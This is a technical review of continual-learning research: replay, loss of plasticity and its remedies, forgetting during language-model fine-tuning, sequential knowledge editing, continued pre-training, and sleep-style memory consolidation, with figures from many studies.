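Replay has long been a normal part of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to *Replay in Deep Learning* (2021), Lin proposed it in 1992, partly because consecutive moments in a task are too alike to make good training batches. The system replays random samples of its experiences as it learns, with no separate offline phase. But *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that old experiences are hard to use in replay when the system's behavior has changed greatly since it collected them.

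*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes a system that forgot a skill even though it had kept every past experience. Its two main parts are a world model with 17 million weights, which predicts the result of each action, and a much smaller actor, which chooses the actions. The actor learns by practising on the world model's predictions. The system learned four tasks in small grid worlds, such as unlocking a door or avoiding lava, and its world model continued to train on the full record of earlier tasks.

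In all three runs, the system failed the same task, finding a way through a wall. Its average reward on that task ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6, while it kept the other three skills. The world model still distinguished success from failure on the lost task as well as it had just after learning it, and only the actor had degraded. A larger buffer could not have helped, because the buffer already held all the system's past experience.

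In the next experiment, the actor practised the damaged task only in attempts simulated by the frozen world model, with no new steps in the real grid world. Standard reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill in any of the three runs, and in one it also ruined the actor's performance on another task. Imitation worked in all three. The actor made many simulated attempts, the world model scored them, and the actor learned to copy the best quarter. Its reward rose from 0.38 to 0.85 in one run. The other two runs both started at 0.66, already above the pass mark, and rose to 0.92 and 0.85, so only one repair started from a severe loss.

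The same procedure can prevent the loss if the system uses it during training. In "dream rehearsal", the system pauses after every 2,000 steps of a new task and makes 50 imitation updates for each earlier task. With this method, it passed all four tasks in all three runs, using about 15% more computation. It also passed every time when it imitated successful real episodes from the buffer instead, with the same number of updates. Real episodes are a workable and simpler alternative, at least in grid worlds, although dreams led to a higher average reward on the hardest task (0.82 against 0.68).

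Imagined experience needs careful grading. In the lava task, almost every imagined attempt ended within the 15 steps that the system looked ahead, but the original grader kept adding predicted rewards after the attempt was over. As a result, 10–38% of the attempts that the actor copied had ended in the lava. The corrected grader weights each reward by the probability that the attempt is still in progress, and ranks attempts that reach a reward above those that only look promising. With this grader, the system's pass rate in later tests of the lava task rose from 27% to 95% in one run, from 19% to 100% in another, and from 42% to 67% in the third.

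With four more tasks, the system passed all eight in every run. But the amount of rehearsal rises with each task. By the eighth, the system was making 350 imitation updates after every 2,000 steps, or 50 for each earlier task. At that rate, a system with 100 earlier tasks would make 5,000.

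## Experiments on the lost ability to learn and on resetting parts of a network

Replay protects old skills, but a network can pass every test of them and still have become worse at learning new ones. Some researchers measure this by training the network on a long series of equally hard tasks and recording how well it does on each one while that task is new. Others occasionally train a copy of the network on a held-out task, measure its progress and discard the copy.

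Progress also depends on how much a network has left to learn. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, allow for this by dividing the improvement by the starting error:

relative gain = (loss before − loss after k training steps) / loss before

A network that reduces its loss from 2.0 to 1.0 has a gain of 50%, and so does one that goes from 0.2 to 0.1.

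The ability to learn here means the ability to fit new data. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, distinguish it from the ability to generalise, which a network can also lose. A network that generalises poorly can still learn its new training examples but does badly on unseen ones. For example, Ash and Adams (2020) found that a network trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it was less accurate on new cases than a network that had all the data from the start.

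### Thousands of two-class tasks

The best-known demonstration of lost ability to learn is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paired the 1,000 categories of ImageNet to make tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained for 250 passes on 1,200 small images and was then tested on 200 others. The researchers reset the output layer at each new task but carried over the weights of the other layers. Because pairs rarely recurred and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, falling accuracy meant that the network was getting worse at learning, not that it had forgotten something.

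According to the preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), a deep network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the accuracy of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, so by then the deep network's hidden layers were giving it almost no advantage. A linear network cannot lose plasticity because its only layer is the output layer, which is reset before each task. The deep network's accuracy declined at every learning rate the researchers tried, although at lower rates it rose for a while first.

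They also tested how general the effect was, using a problem that needed less computation. For each of 800 tasks, they shuffled the pixels of every MNIST digit in the same way, with a new pattern for each task. Accuracy again rose at first and then fell steadily. Larger networks lost less, but even one with 10,000 units per layer lost some of its ability to learn over 150 tasks. Accuracy still declined when the pattern changed only once every million examples.

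The reinforcement learning results were more dramatic. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, learned to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm also used to tune language models. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. The ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

The ant robot also failed when the friction never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every attempt. Published experiments with this robot typically stop at 3 million steps, so they would miss this. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the ant forgetting a good way of walking and then being unable to relearn it. Its data kept changing even under constant friction, because a robot's experiences change as it learns to behave differently.

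Part of the failure came from Adam, the method PPO used to set the size of each update. With its usual settings, a sudden large gradient can cause a very large change in the weights. Better settings helped considerably, but the ant still lost plasticity.

### Proposed causes

The learning algorithm was the same on the first task and the last, so the difference must come from the weights. A new network starts with small random weights. Dohare and colleagues found that three useful properties of that starting state faded as plasticity declined.

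First, some units stopped working. Most of the networks used ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, the gradient through it is also zero, so training cannot change its incoming weights. In the shuffled-digit test, up to 25% of the units were stuck at zero after 800 tasks.

The average size of the weights also grew, which can slow learning. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain this through the effective learning rate. In a network whose output does not change when all its weights double, what matters is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. If η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, then for ordinary gradient descent:

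effective learning rate = η / ‖θ‖²

Doubling the weights therefore cuts the effective rate to a quarter. With Adam, the divisor is ‖θ‖, so doubling the weights halves the rate. Networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, behave approximately like this.

The remaining change was a fall in effective rank, a measure of how many independent features a layer computes. It comes from the layer's outputs on a sample of inputs, arranged as a matrix. The singular values of that matrix give the strength of each independent pattern in the outputs. If pᵢ is the share of the total strength in pattern i, then:

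effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, because the layer is computing nearly the same thing many times. One dominant pattern may be enough for the current task, but it leaves the network little to use in learning the next one.

*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) proposes another cause, based on curvature, which describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. It suggests that long training leaves fewer directions in which the loss curves, and so fewer in which later training can make progress. The paper also finds that dead units, falling rank and shrinking updates each fail to explain the loss of plasticity in at least one of the settings it tests.

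There is strong evidence that no single cause explains the loss of plasticity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) examines the size and rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units. For each measure, a higher value went with more plasticity in some constructed learning problems and less in others. Dohare and colleagues also found that dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made plasticity loss worse, even though the number of inactive units, weight size and effective rank were all about the same as without it.

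Wang and colleagues prove that a network can have a high rank and still learn nothing. In their example, a network represents most inputs differently but two of them identically, and the new task requires opposite answers for those two. The two answers push each output weight equally in opposite directions, so the output weights stay at zero. While they are zero, the earlier layer gets no gradient either. The example is artificial, but it shows that a diagnostic has to take the new task into account. Their proposed measure combines the strength of the gradient on that task with its consistency across batches of data. It predicted more reliably than older measures which saved versions of a network would learn best.

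Lyle et al. (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, conclude that several mechanisms can each cause a network to lose its ability to learn, so a remedy for one may leave the others in place. They find that layer normalisation and weight decay work well together. Dohare and colleagues found that a different form of normalisation helped early on but then made the decline steeper.

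### Remedies that run continuously

The simplest remedy is L2 regularisation, which, like weight decay, pulls weights towards zero. On ImageNet, it let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It did less well with the shuffled digits, where units kept dying. For the ant, only strong regularisation prevented the decline, but that also stopped the robot from finding a better way to walk.

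*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes a method that pulls weights towards their initial values, rather than towards 0 as L2 regularisation does. For example, a weight that started at 0.3 and has reached 2.3 is pulled back towards 0.3. The reasoning is that new networks learn well, so staying near the starting state should help even if nobody knows which of its properties matters.

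Shrink and perturb, which Ash and Adams introduced, adds noise:

new weight = s × old weight + a small random number

Here s is slightly below 1. Shrinking limits the size of the weights, and the noise can make a dead unit active again. Dohare and colleagues applied this method at every update and found that it almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on shuffled digits. Too little noise had no effect, however, and too much made the problem much worse.

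Their own method, continual backpropagation, replaces a few units at a time and leaves the rest alone:

1. After each ordinary training update, it scores every hidden unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It keeps a running average of this score.
2. It excludes units that it has replaced recently, since they have had no time to become useful.
3. At a set rate, it picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights.
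4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb the network's answers until training finds a use for it.

For example, a unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 scores 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. A dead unit scores zero, so the method soon replaces it. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000 per update, the method replaces about one unit every 200 updates.

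With this method, accuracy was higher on the 5,000th ImageNet task than on the first. The network also reached its best accuracy on that task in about ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a new network, so something useful had carried over from earlier tasks. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than the new network's. The ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps at constant friction only when continual backpropagation was combined with mild L2 regularisation.

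The method does not protect old skills, however, because the score is based only on current data. In a phone keyboard that has received only Spanish text for a year, a unit that only English needs would score low and could be among the first to be reset. Dohare and colleagues suggest a score that also reflects older data but have not built one.

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested remedies for plasticity loss on systems that learn from experience gathered with their current behaviour, as PPO does. Several remedies that had worked in other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy. A group of methods they call "regenerative" helped consistently.

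### Resets and higher learning rates

Other remedies act at intervals, so they are easier to fit into an offline phase. A full reset restores plasticity completely, but the network loses everything it knew. Nikishin and colleagues showed that many reinforcement learning systems perform better if engineers occasionally reset the network but keep its stored experiences, from which it then relearns. Dohare and colleagues point out that this is practical only with a large store; without one, the ant would have to learn to walk again from scratch.

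A partial reset, of some layers or only the inactive units, discards less than a full one. ReDo checks for inactive units at fixed intervals and resets them. In a test on the ant, it worked best when it checked every 100 updates, and it then did much better than standard PPO but worse than L2 regularisation alone. The comparison was preliminary, and the researchers who ran it had developed a competing method.

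Raising the learning rate again may have some of the same effect without discarding any weights. Lyle and colleagues first stop the effective learning rate from shrinking by rescaling each layer's weights to their original size after every update. They then raise the learning rate either on a fixed schedule or when a statistical test detects a change in the loss.

They tested this on addition modulo 117, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 117. They trained a network on 20% of all pairs of numbers. Such networks typically memorise the training pairs within about a thousand steps but may answer the other pairs correctly only much later, a delayed improvement called grokking. Raising the effective learning rate could trigger that improvement at any point in training. The technique also improved generalisation in reinforcement learning and in image classifiers that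 received data in stages. The increase has to be temporary, because large updates help the network replace old features but prevent the fine adjustments needed for good accuracy.

The table compares what each remedy puts at risk.

| Remedy | When it acts | Old knowledge at risk |
|---|---|---|
| L2 or pull towards initial weights | Every update | Anything current data does not reinforce |
| Shrink and perturb | Every update | The same, plus damage from noise |
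| Continual backpropagation | Every update, a few units at a time | Units the current task does not use |
| Higher learning rate | On a schedule or when triggered | Features that large updates overwrite |
| Partial reset | At intervals | Whatever the reset parts held |
| Full reset | At intervals | Everything outside the stored data |

The continuous methods produced the best results in these experiments, and none of them needs a pause. But few of the experiments tested whether a remedy can reverse a decline. Most applied it from the first task, which shows only that it can prevent one.

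### Whether replay is enough

Replay alone does not reliably preserve plasticity, even when the system keeps all its data. Dohare and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They started with five categories and added five more at each of 19 later stages. At every stage, the network trained for 200 passes on all the images from the categories so far, which amounts to complete replay. They compared it with a network that started from random weights at each stage.

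The earlier training helped at first but reduced accuracy after 40 categories, and with all 100 the continuously trained network was 5% less accurate than the new one. Shrink and perturb reduced the gap, and continual backpropagation eliminated it. The learning rate had returned to its high starting value at every stage, so raising it on a schedule was not enough here either. Lyle and colleagues' method also controls the size of the weights, which this network limited only through mild L2 regularisation.

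Replay may still slow the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues think that plasticity matters most for systems with small stores of experience or none, because a large store dilutes the new data and makes the change less abrupt. Liu and Mou tested the effect of abruptness by replacing the sudden switch between tasks with a series of mixed datasets, in which the share of examples from the old task fell gradually from 100% to zero. This and other ways of smoothing the change substantially reduced the loss of plasticity on four benchmarks. Liu and Mou argue that a sudden change can leave the weights in a poor position for the new task, whereas after a small change, training can follow the good solution as it moves. Their proof assumes that the loss function is bowl-shaped around that solution.

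They conclude that standard benchmarks may exaggerate the problem, since real-world data rarely changes as abruptly as it does when every pixel is rearranged at once. Gradual change does not always prevent the problem, though. In another of Dohare and colleagues' tests, only one input bit changed at a time, and the network's error still rose with all six types of unit tested. That network had only five hidden units, so it had little spare capacity.

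### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether GPT-style models trained on real text lose the ability to learn. They trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents tokens as numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. Training continued for up to 48 of these cycles, each with new text.

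After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language not in the cycle. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text during this training. A smaller area means the loss fell sooner. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese.

All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Larger models first benefited from the other languages. For the 314-million model, the area shrank by more than 1.5% before it started to grow again. If P is the number of parameters, the decline began after roughly this many 5-billion-token tasks:

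number of tasks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare these predictions with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of initial training. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. Both results fit the formula, but they are a weak test of it because many other formulas would fit them too.

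The effect was also small, and often obscured by the effect of which language came last. A model that had just finished English learned Vietnamese better than one that had just finished Japanese. A model that starts Vietnamese with a higher loss also gets a larger area even if it improves just as fast, so the area reflects both starting loss and speed of learning. The researchers compared each model with its own performance after one cycle, so a decline does not mean that a new model would have learned Vietnamese better.

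Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens of mixed text, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. These figures have different baselines, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in the mixed run and after a full cycle of 40 billion in the sequential run.

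Inactive units and growing weights, the usual explanations, accounted for the decline no better than they did in image networks. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while learning continued to get worse. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles after the decline had begun.

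The loss of learning ability in these experiments matters less for large models in use today than the results might suggest, because developers usually freeze those models before release and fine-tuning involves only a few further tasks. Dohare and colleagues expect their method to improve fine-tuning little, since earlier training tends to help at that stage. The risk is greater for a developer who plans to update one model for years instead of periodically training a new one. None of these experiments followed a large model through thousands of such updates.

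It is also unclear what drawbacks prevention would have at that scale. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a common strength of weight decay, and their models still declined. They cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that stronger weight decay made language models more adaptable but less accurate at the end of their initial training. A developer who used stronger weight decay would release a slightly worse model now so that later versions could learn more.

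## Experiments on consolidating experience into a language model's weights

A developer who keeps training the same language model has to preserve both its existing knowledge and its ability to learn. Even one round of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) can damage skills that the dataset does not exercise.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Generative replay works better in language models than in image networks, because generating realistic text is what they already do. In one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, a model with 205 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. It improved at mathematics but became worse at predicting the web text. It forgot least when training included a penalty for changing its predictions on replayed text. The penalty is the KL divergence, which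 for each next token is:

KL = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. If the old model gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.51. If the probabilities haven't changed, it is 0. The penalty worked about as well on text that the old model had generated as on real web text.

The same was true when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model, was trained on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Its original training text is not public, so the model generated its own replay text. The KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on another developer's web text made the drop larger, possibly because the model then had a second unfamiliar body of text to learn. When the original data are public, developers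 can use both those data and the model's own output. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, a large open model, on a mix of both with new material.

Replay cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Language models store roughly 2–4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. After training on 20 tokens per parameter, a small model could learn Spanish with the KL penalty without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve at Spanish only by losing some English.

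The training method also affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers it did not write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did as well or better on the new tasks. The paper attributes the advantage to training on the model's own answers, not to other features such as a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model forgets more the further its predictions move from the original model's, and that reinforcement learning moves them much less for the same gain.

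*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to answer science questions. The model learned the task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning did more damage to the internal circuits behind old skills. Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach new facts. A model that has never read the new prime minister's name will almost never write it, so there is rarely a right answer to reward.

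### Thousands of single-fact edits

Knowledge editing updates facts with less compute. An editing method finds the weights that matter most when the model completes a sentence such as "The prime minister of Norway is", then calculates a small change to them that produces the new answer. The side effects of these changes can accumulate, which makes editing one of the clearest causes of degradation over time in language models.

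In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, LLaMA models edited with a method called MEMIT collapsed within 100 edits. They scored 0.0 on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics and produced strings of random punctuation. A newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved most of their abilities over the same number of edits.

The number of edits that degrades a model varies too much between studies to give a general limit. In *HiEdit* (2026), most older methods caused a sharp decline in Llama-3-8B after 5,000 edits, while the new method avoided such a decline up to 20,000 edits. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two older methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B to near-zero accuracy on language tests after 100 edits.

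Each of these papers introduces a method and finds it more durable than its rivals, so independent tests are especially valuable. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, preserved general abilities, but in *ManiEdit*, MOSE collapsed by 500 edits. This may be because the edits in *ManiEdit* were free-form passages instead of single facts. Still, an operator cannot assume that a method that is durable on one kind of material will be durable on another.

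Growing weights are a likely cause, as they were for some networks that lost the ability to learn. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that the overall size of the edited weights drifted over 10,000 edits as general ability declined. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that general abilities depend heavily on a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, those in which it amplifies its input most, and that repeated edits disrupt these directions. Protecting them preserved much of the models' general ability for up to 20,000 edits.

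*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also found that models stayed stable through 10,000 edits when the editing method gave a result equivalent to making all the edits in one batch. This suggests that an operator who has kept the original weights and a list of edits could repair a collapsed model offline by restoring those weights and applying the whole list at once. These studies measured how well methods prevent collapse, but did not test whether a collapsed model can recover.

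Editors can also leave most of the network unchanged. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only a lookup table for short word sequences, and the edited model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. *UniEdit* (2025) found that the most durable editors store edits and retrieve them when they are relevant to a question. The performance of one of these, GRACE, barely declined as the number of edits grew, but it rarely recognised the same fact in different words.

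### Continued pre-training with replay

Pre-training is the long initial training that gives a language model most of its knowledge. Continued pre-training resumes it on newer text. Developers usually lower the learning rate to a small value by the end of pre-training, which leaves the model slow to learn anything new. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied "re-warming", which raises the rate again before the new training.

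Re-warming, or raising the learning rate again, helps the model learn but also increases forgetting. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), by Ibrahim and colleagues, combined it with replay, which mixes old text into the new. They raised the learning rate to its original peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then lowered it to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and used replay without adding training compute. When as little as 1% of the training text was old, the model forgot significantly less. When 50% was old, its average loss on old and new text was as low as or lower than that of a model trained on the combined data, even when the new text was German and the old text mostly English.

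Testing a single update reveals little about the effects of years of updates. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a web crawl from May 2013, then updated them 113 times in a row, once with each later crawl until July 2024. They compared these models with seven others, each trained from scratch about two years after the last.

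The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter models. Each number is a model's average log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, minus that of a model trained on all the months together. Lower is better, and 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher. In the rows marked "falling peak", the learning rate rises to a lower peak each month.

| Training | Tokens | Older months | Current month | Future months |
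|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, falling peak | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half old text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half old text, falling peak | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for each month so far, falling peak | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Retrained every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

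Training on a mix of half old and half new text, with a falling peak learning rate, took 2.6 times less computation than repeated retraining. It came very close to retraining's performance on text from older months and did better on text from current ones. Giving every month an equal share of the mix preserved performance on old text slightly better but left too little room for new text, which made up only 1% of the training text by the hundredth month.

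Continual training saves compute by not starting over seven times. The last retrained model was trained on only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continually trained one, and it scored slightly higher on a set of 22 general tasks (50.6% against 49.3%). For a developer who needs one up-to-date model and no intermediate versions, retraining once could therefore take less compute and work at least as well.

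Frequent updates also need lower learning rates. Li and colleagues got the best results on current text with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴ in each monthly update, 30 times lower than in the initial training, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had returned to the original peak. Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own updates were smaller and more frequent.

Replay can preserve outdated knowledge that a model would do better without. On documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, making old text half of the training mix, with a falling peak, reduced the model's disadvantage on current versions from 0.070 to 0.039. On PyTorch, a library from 2016, the same change worsened the result from −0.002 to 0.070, because many of the replayed pages predated PyTorch's release. No single share of old text is best for both libraries.

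Ordinary web crawls already contain some replay. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) points out that 60–70% of the addresses in recent crawls also appear in earlier ones. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on text from after each model's knowledge cutoff, usually 6 billion tokens, and tested them with questions from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores on events after the cutoff rose for five of the six models, by an average of 0.043. Scores on earlier events rose too, and average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original.

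These averages hide many changes in individual answers. In the true-or-false questions about earlier events, OLMo2-7B corrected 26.0% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Across 191 pairs of results, Öncel and colleagues found this relation:

share spoiled = 0.60 × share corrected + 0.025

A model that corrects 20% of its answers would therefore change about 14.5% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance rather than learning or forgetting. A model that guessed at random before and after training would correct 25% of its true-or-false answers and change 25% from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess is less likely, OLMo2-7B corrected only 7.8% of its answers and changed 5.7% from right to wrong.

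This study comes closer than most to a test of repair, because it starts with models that are already out of date. Llama-3.2-3B scored about 0.53 on questions about events before its training cutoff and 0.484 on questions about later events. Continued pre-training raised the second score to 0.540 and left the first almost unchanged. This shows that offline training can recover much of the accuracy a model loses when the world changes, provided the training includes text about those changes. It does not prove a full recovery, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

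Models that had trained on more tokens per parameter generally gained less, which fits the idea that they had less room. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, and the models also differed in their data and design. LoRA trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, which makes an update easy to undo. It worked about as well as changing every weight, as long as the add-ons were large enough. But in the mathematics experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, LoRA produced less learning and more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

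### Sleep with spare weights

*Language Models Need Sleep*, which first appeared in September 2025, tackles the shortage of room directly. Behrouz and colleagues use a network called Hope, whose blocks update at different rates. Suppose one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Each update of the faster block can overwrite what it has just learned, so the system sleeps first and copies that knowledge into the slower block:

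1. It calculates the faster block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It keeps the current model as a teacher and creates a student that has the new weights, plus a small group of previously inactive weights in the slower block.
3. It trains only the newly activated weights, until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that the faster block had gained in earlier sleeps, so that they are free for later use.

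This process is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a large one, but here the student is larger than the teacher. It writes text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. It also continues passages that the teacher has written, and reinforcement learning rewards it for a close match:

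reward = γ × (1 if the meaning matches, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If it exceeds a threshold, the second part of the reward is zero. The setting γ determines how much meaning counts relative to wording.

A stage called "dreaming" follows consolidation. The model reads a passage and writes several texts based on it, with some randomly chosen weights active to encourage unusual combinations. The system keeps the texts that would change the model most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model gets a reward for the text that trained it. Dreaming therefore requires a test with known answers, which an operator may not have for a new day's experience.

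Behrouz and colleagues first tested consolidation without dreaming. On three text-classification datasets whose categories arrived in stages, Hope had the highest accuracy, beating several other continual learning methods and a version of Hope without the distillation step. In another test, the models read material about Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training, and then translated from both. A model that relied only on its context did much worse after the second language. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone.

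The longest test was BABILong, which hides facts in very long texts. Hope's scores stayed almost perfect up to 10 million tokens, while those of two other small models with built-in memory fell sharply beyond about 1 million. All three models had trained on the benchmark's own tasks, and they scored much lower without that training.

A model using the full method, including dreaming, had to learn facts from encyclopedia passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages again. SEAL, an earlier method, also lets a model write its own training text. The table shows accuracy after the model learned from one passage and after it learned from 200 passages together.

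| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without random weights in dreams | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Sleep without selection of dreams | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, and SEAL had already achieved most of that improvement. The 200-passage test had 974 questions, so chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.6 points. The 3-point lead over SEAL is therefore modest evidence that the rest of the method helps.

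Other gains were also small. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, sleep raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 73.8% to 79.2%. A similar distillation method without spare weights scored 76.6%. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference between the two methods is less than one problem. Sleep without the spare weights scored 78.2%. On eight visual puzzles from ARC, with five attempts at each, a 1-billion-parameter model succeeded 32 times with sleep (80%) and 29 times with SEAL (72.5%).

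Sleep took four times as long as supervised fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. But when Behrouz and colleagues used each method to train models to the same mathematics scores, fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline, though, since it had left three of six mathematics scores below those of the original models. Behrouz and colleagues did not compare sleep with SEAL or the other distillation method at equal computation.

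None of these experiments tested repair, because none began with a model that had already degraded. They show that sleep can help a fresh model retain more of what it reads. The method may be unsuited to repair, because the teacher is the model as it is just before sleep. If the model has already forgotten English grammar, the teacher lacks it too and cannot restore it. The implementation that Behrouz and colleagues recommend also includes a fixed number of spare weights from the start and masks them until needed, so a system that slept every night for years might run out of them.

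### Several passes over the same text

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* deals with a shorter kind of memory. Most language models keep an attention cache, a record of every token in the context window that they consult when they predict the next one. The cache grows with the text, so some models add layers with a fixed-size memory. These layers store the text in a matrix S of fast weights, which changes with each token:

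new S = α × old S + β × v kᵀ

The vectors k and v represent the current token, α controls how much of the old memory remains, and β controls how strongly the model writes the new token. When the window is full, an ordinary model of this kind discards the cache and keeps only what it stored in S during a single pass. In the proposed sleep, the model processes the text in the window several times before discarding the cache, and refines S on each pass. During training, it learns to write memories that will be useful later. After sleep, it answers in a single pass, so users don't wait longer.

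The first test used a rule that repeatedly transforms a string of 24 bits. A small four-layer model read four strings, lost access to each in turn, and then had to give the first bit of each string after 32 transformations. It got all four bits right about 10% of the time with one pass, about 20% with two, and more than 30% with three or four, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The amount to remember was the same throughout, so the extra passes must have helped the model work out the answers.

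In another test, a ten-layer model read the links of a shuffled chain and had to say which item came a certain number of links after a given item. With one pass, it made little progress on questions spanning four or more links. Only the model with four passes began to learn questions spanning 16 links.

The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, Jet-Nemotron with 2 billion parameters and Ouro with 1.4 billion, on arithmetic word problems of 2,000 to 3,300 tokens. The window held 2,000 tokens, and the models could not write out their reasoning.

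| Model | Operations in the problem | One pass | Several passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron | 6 | 74.2% | 81.2% (six passes) |
| Jet-Nemotron | 8 | 35.1% | 38.8% (six passes) |
| Ouro | 6 | 41.9% | 61.5% (four passes) |
| Ouro | 8 | 21.0% | 27.2% (four passes) |

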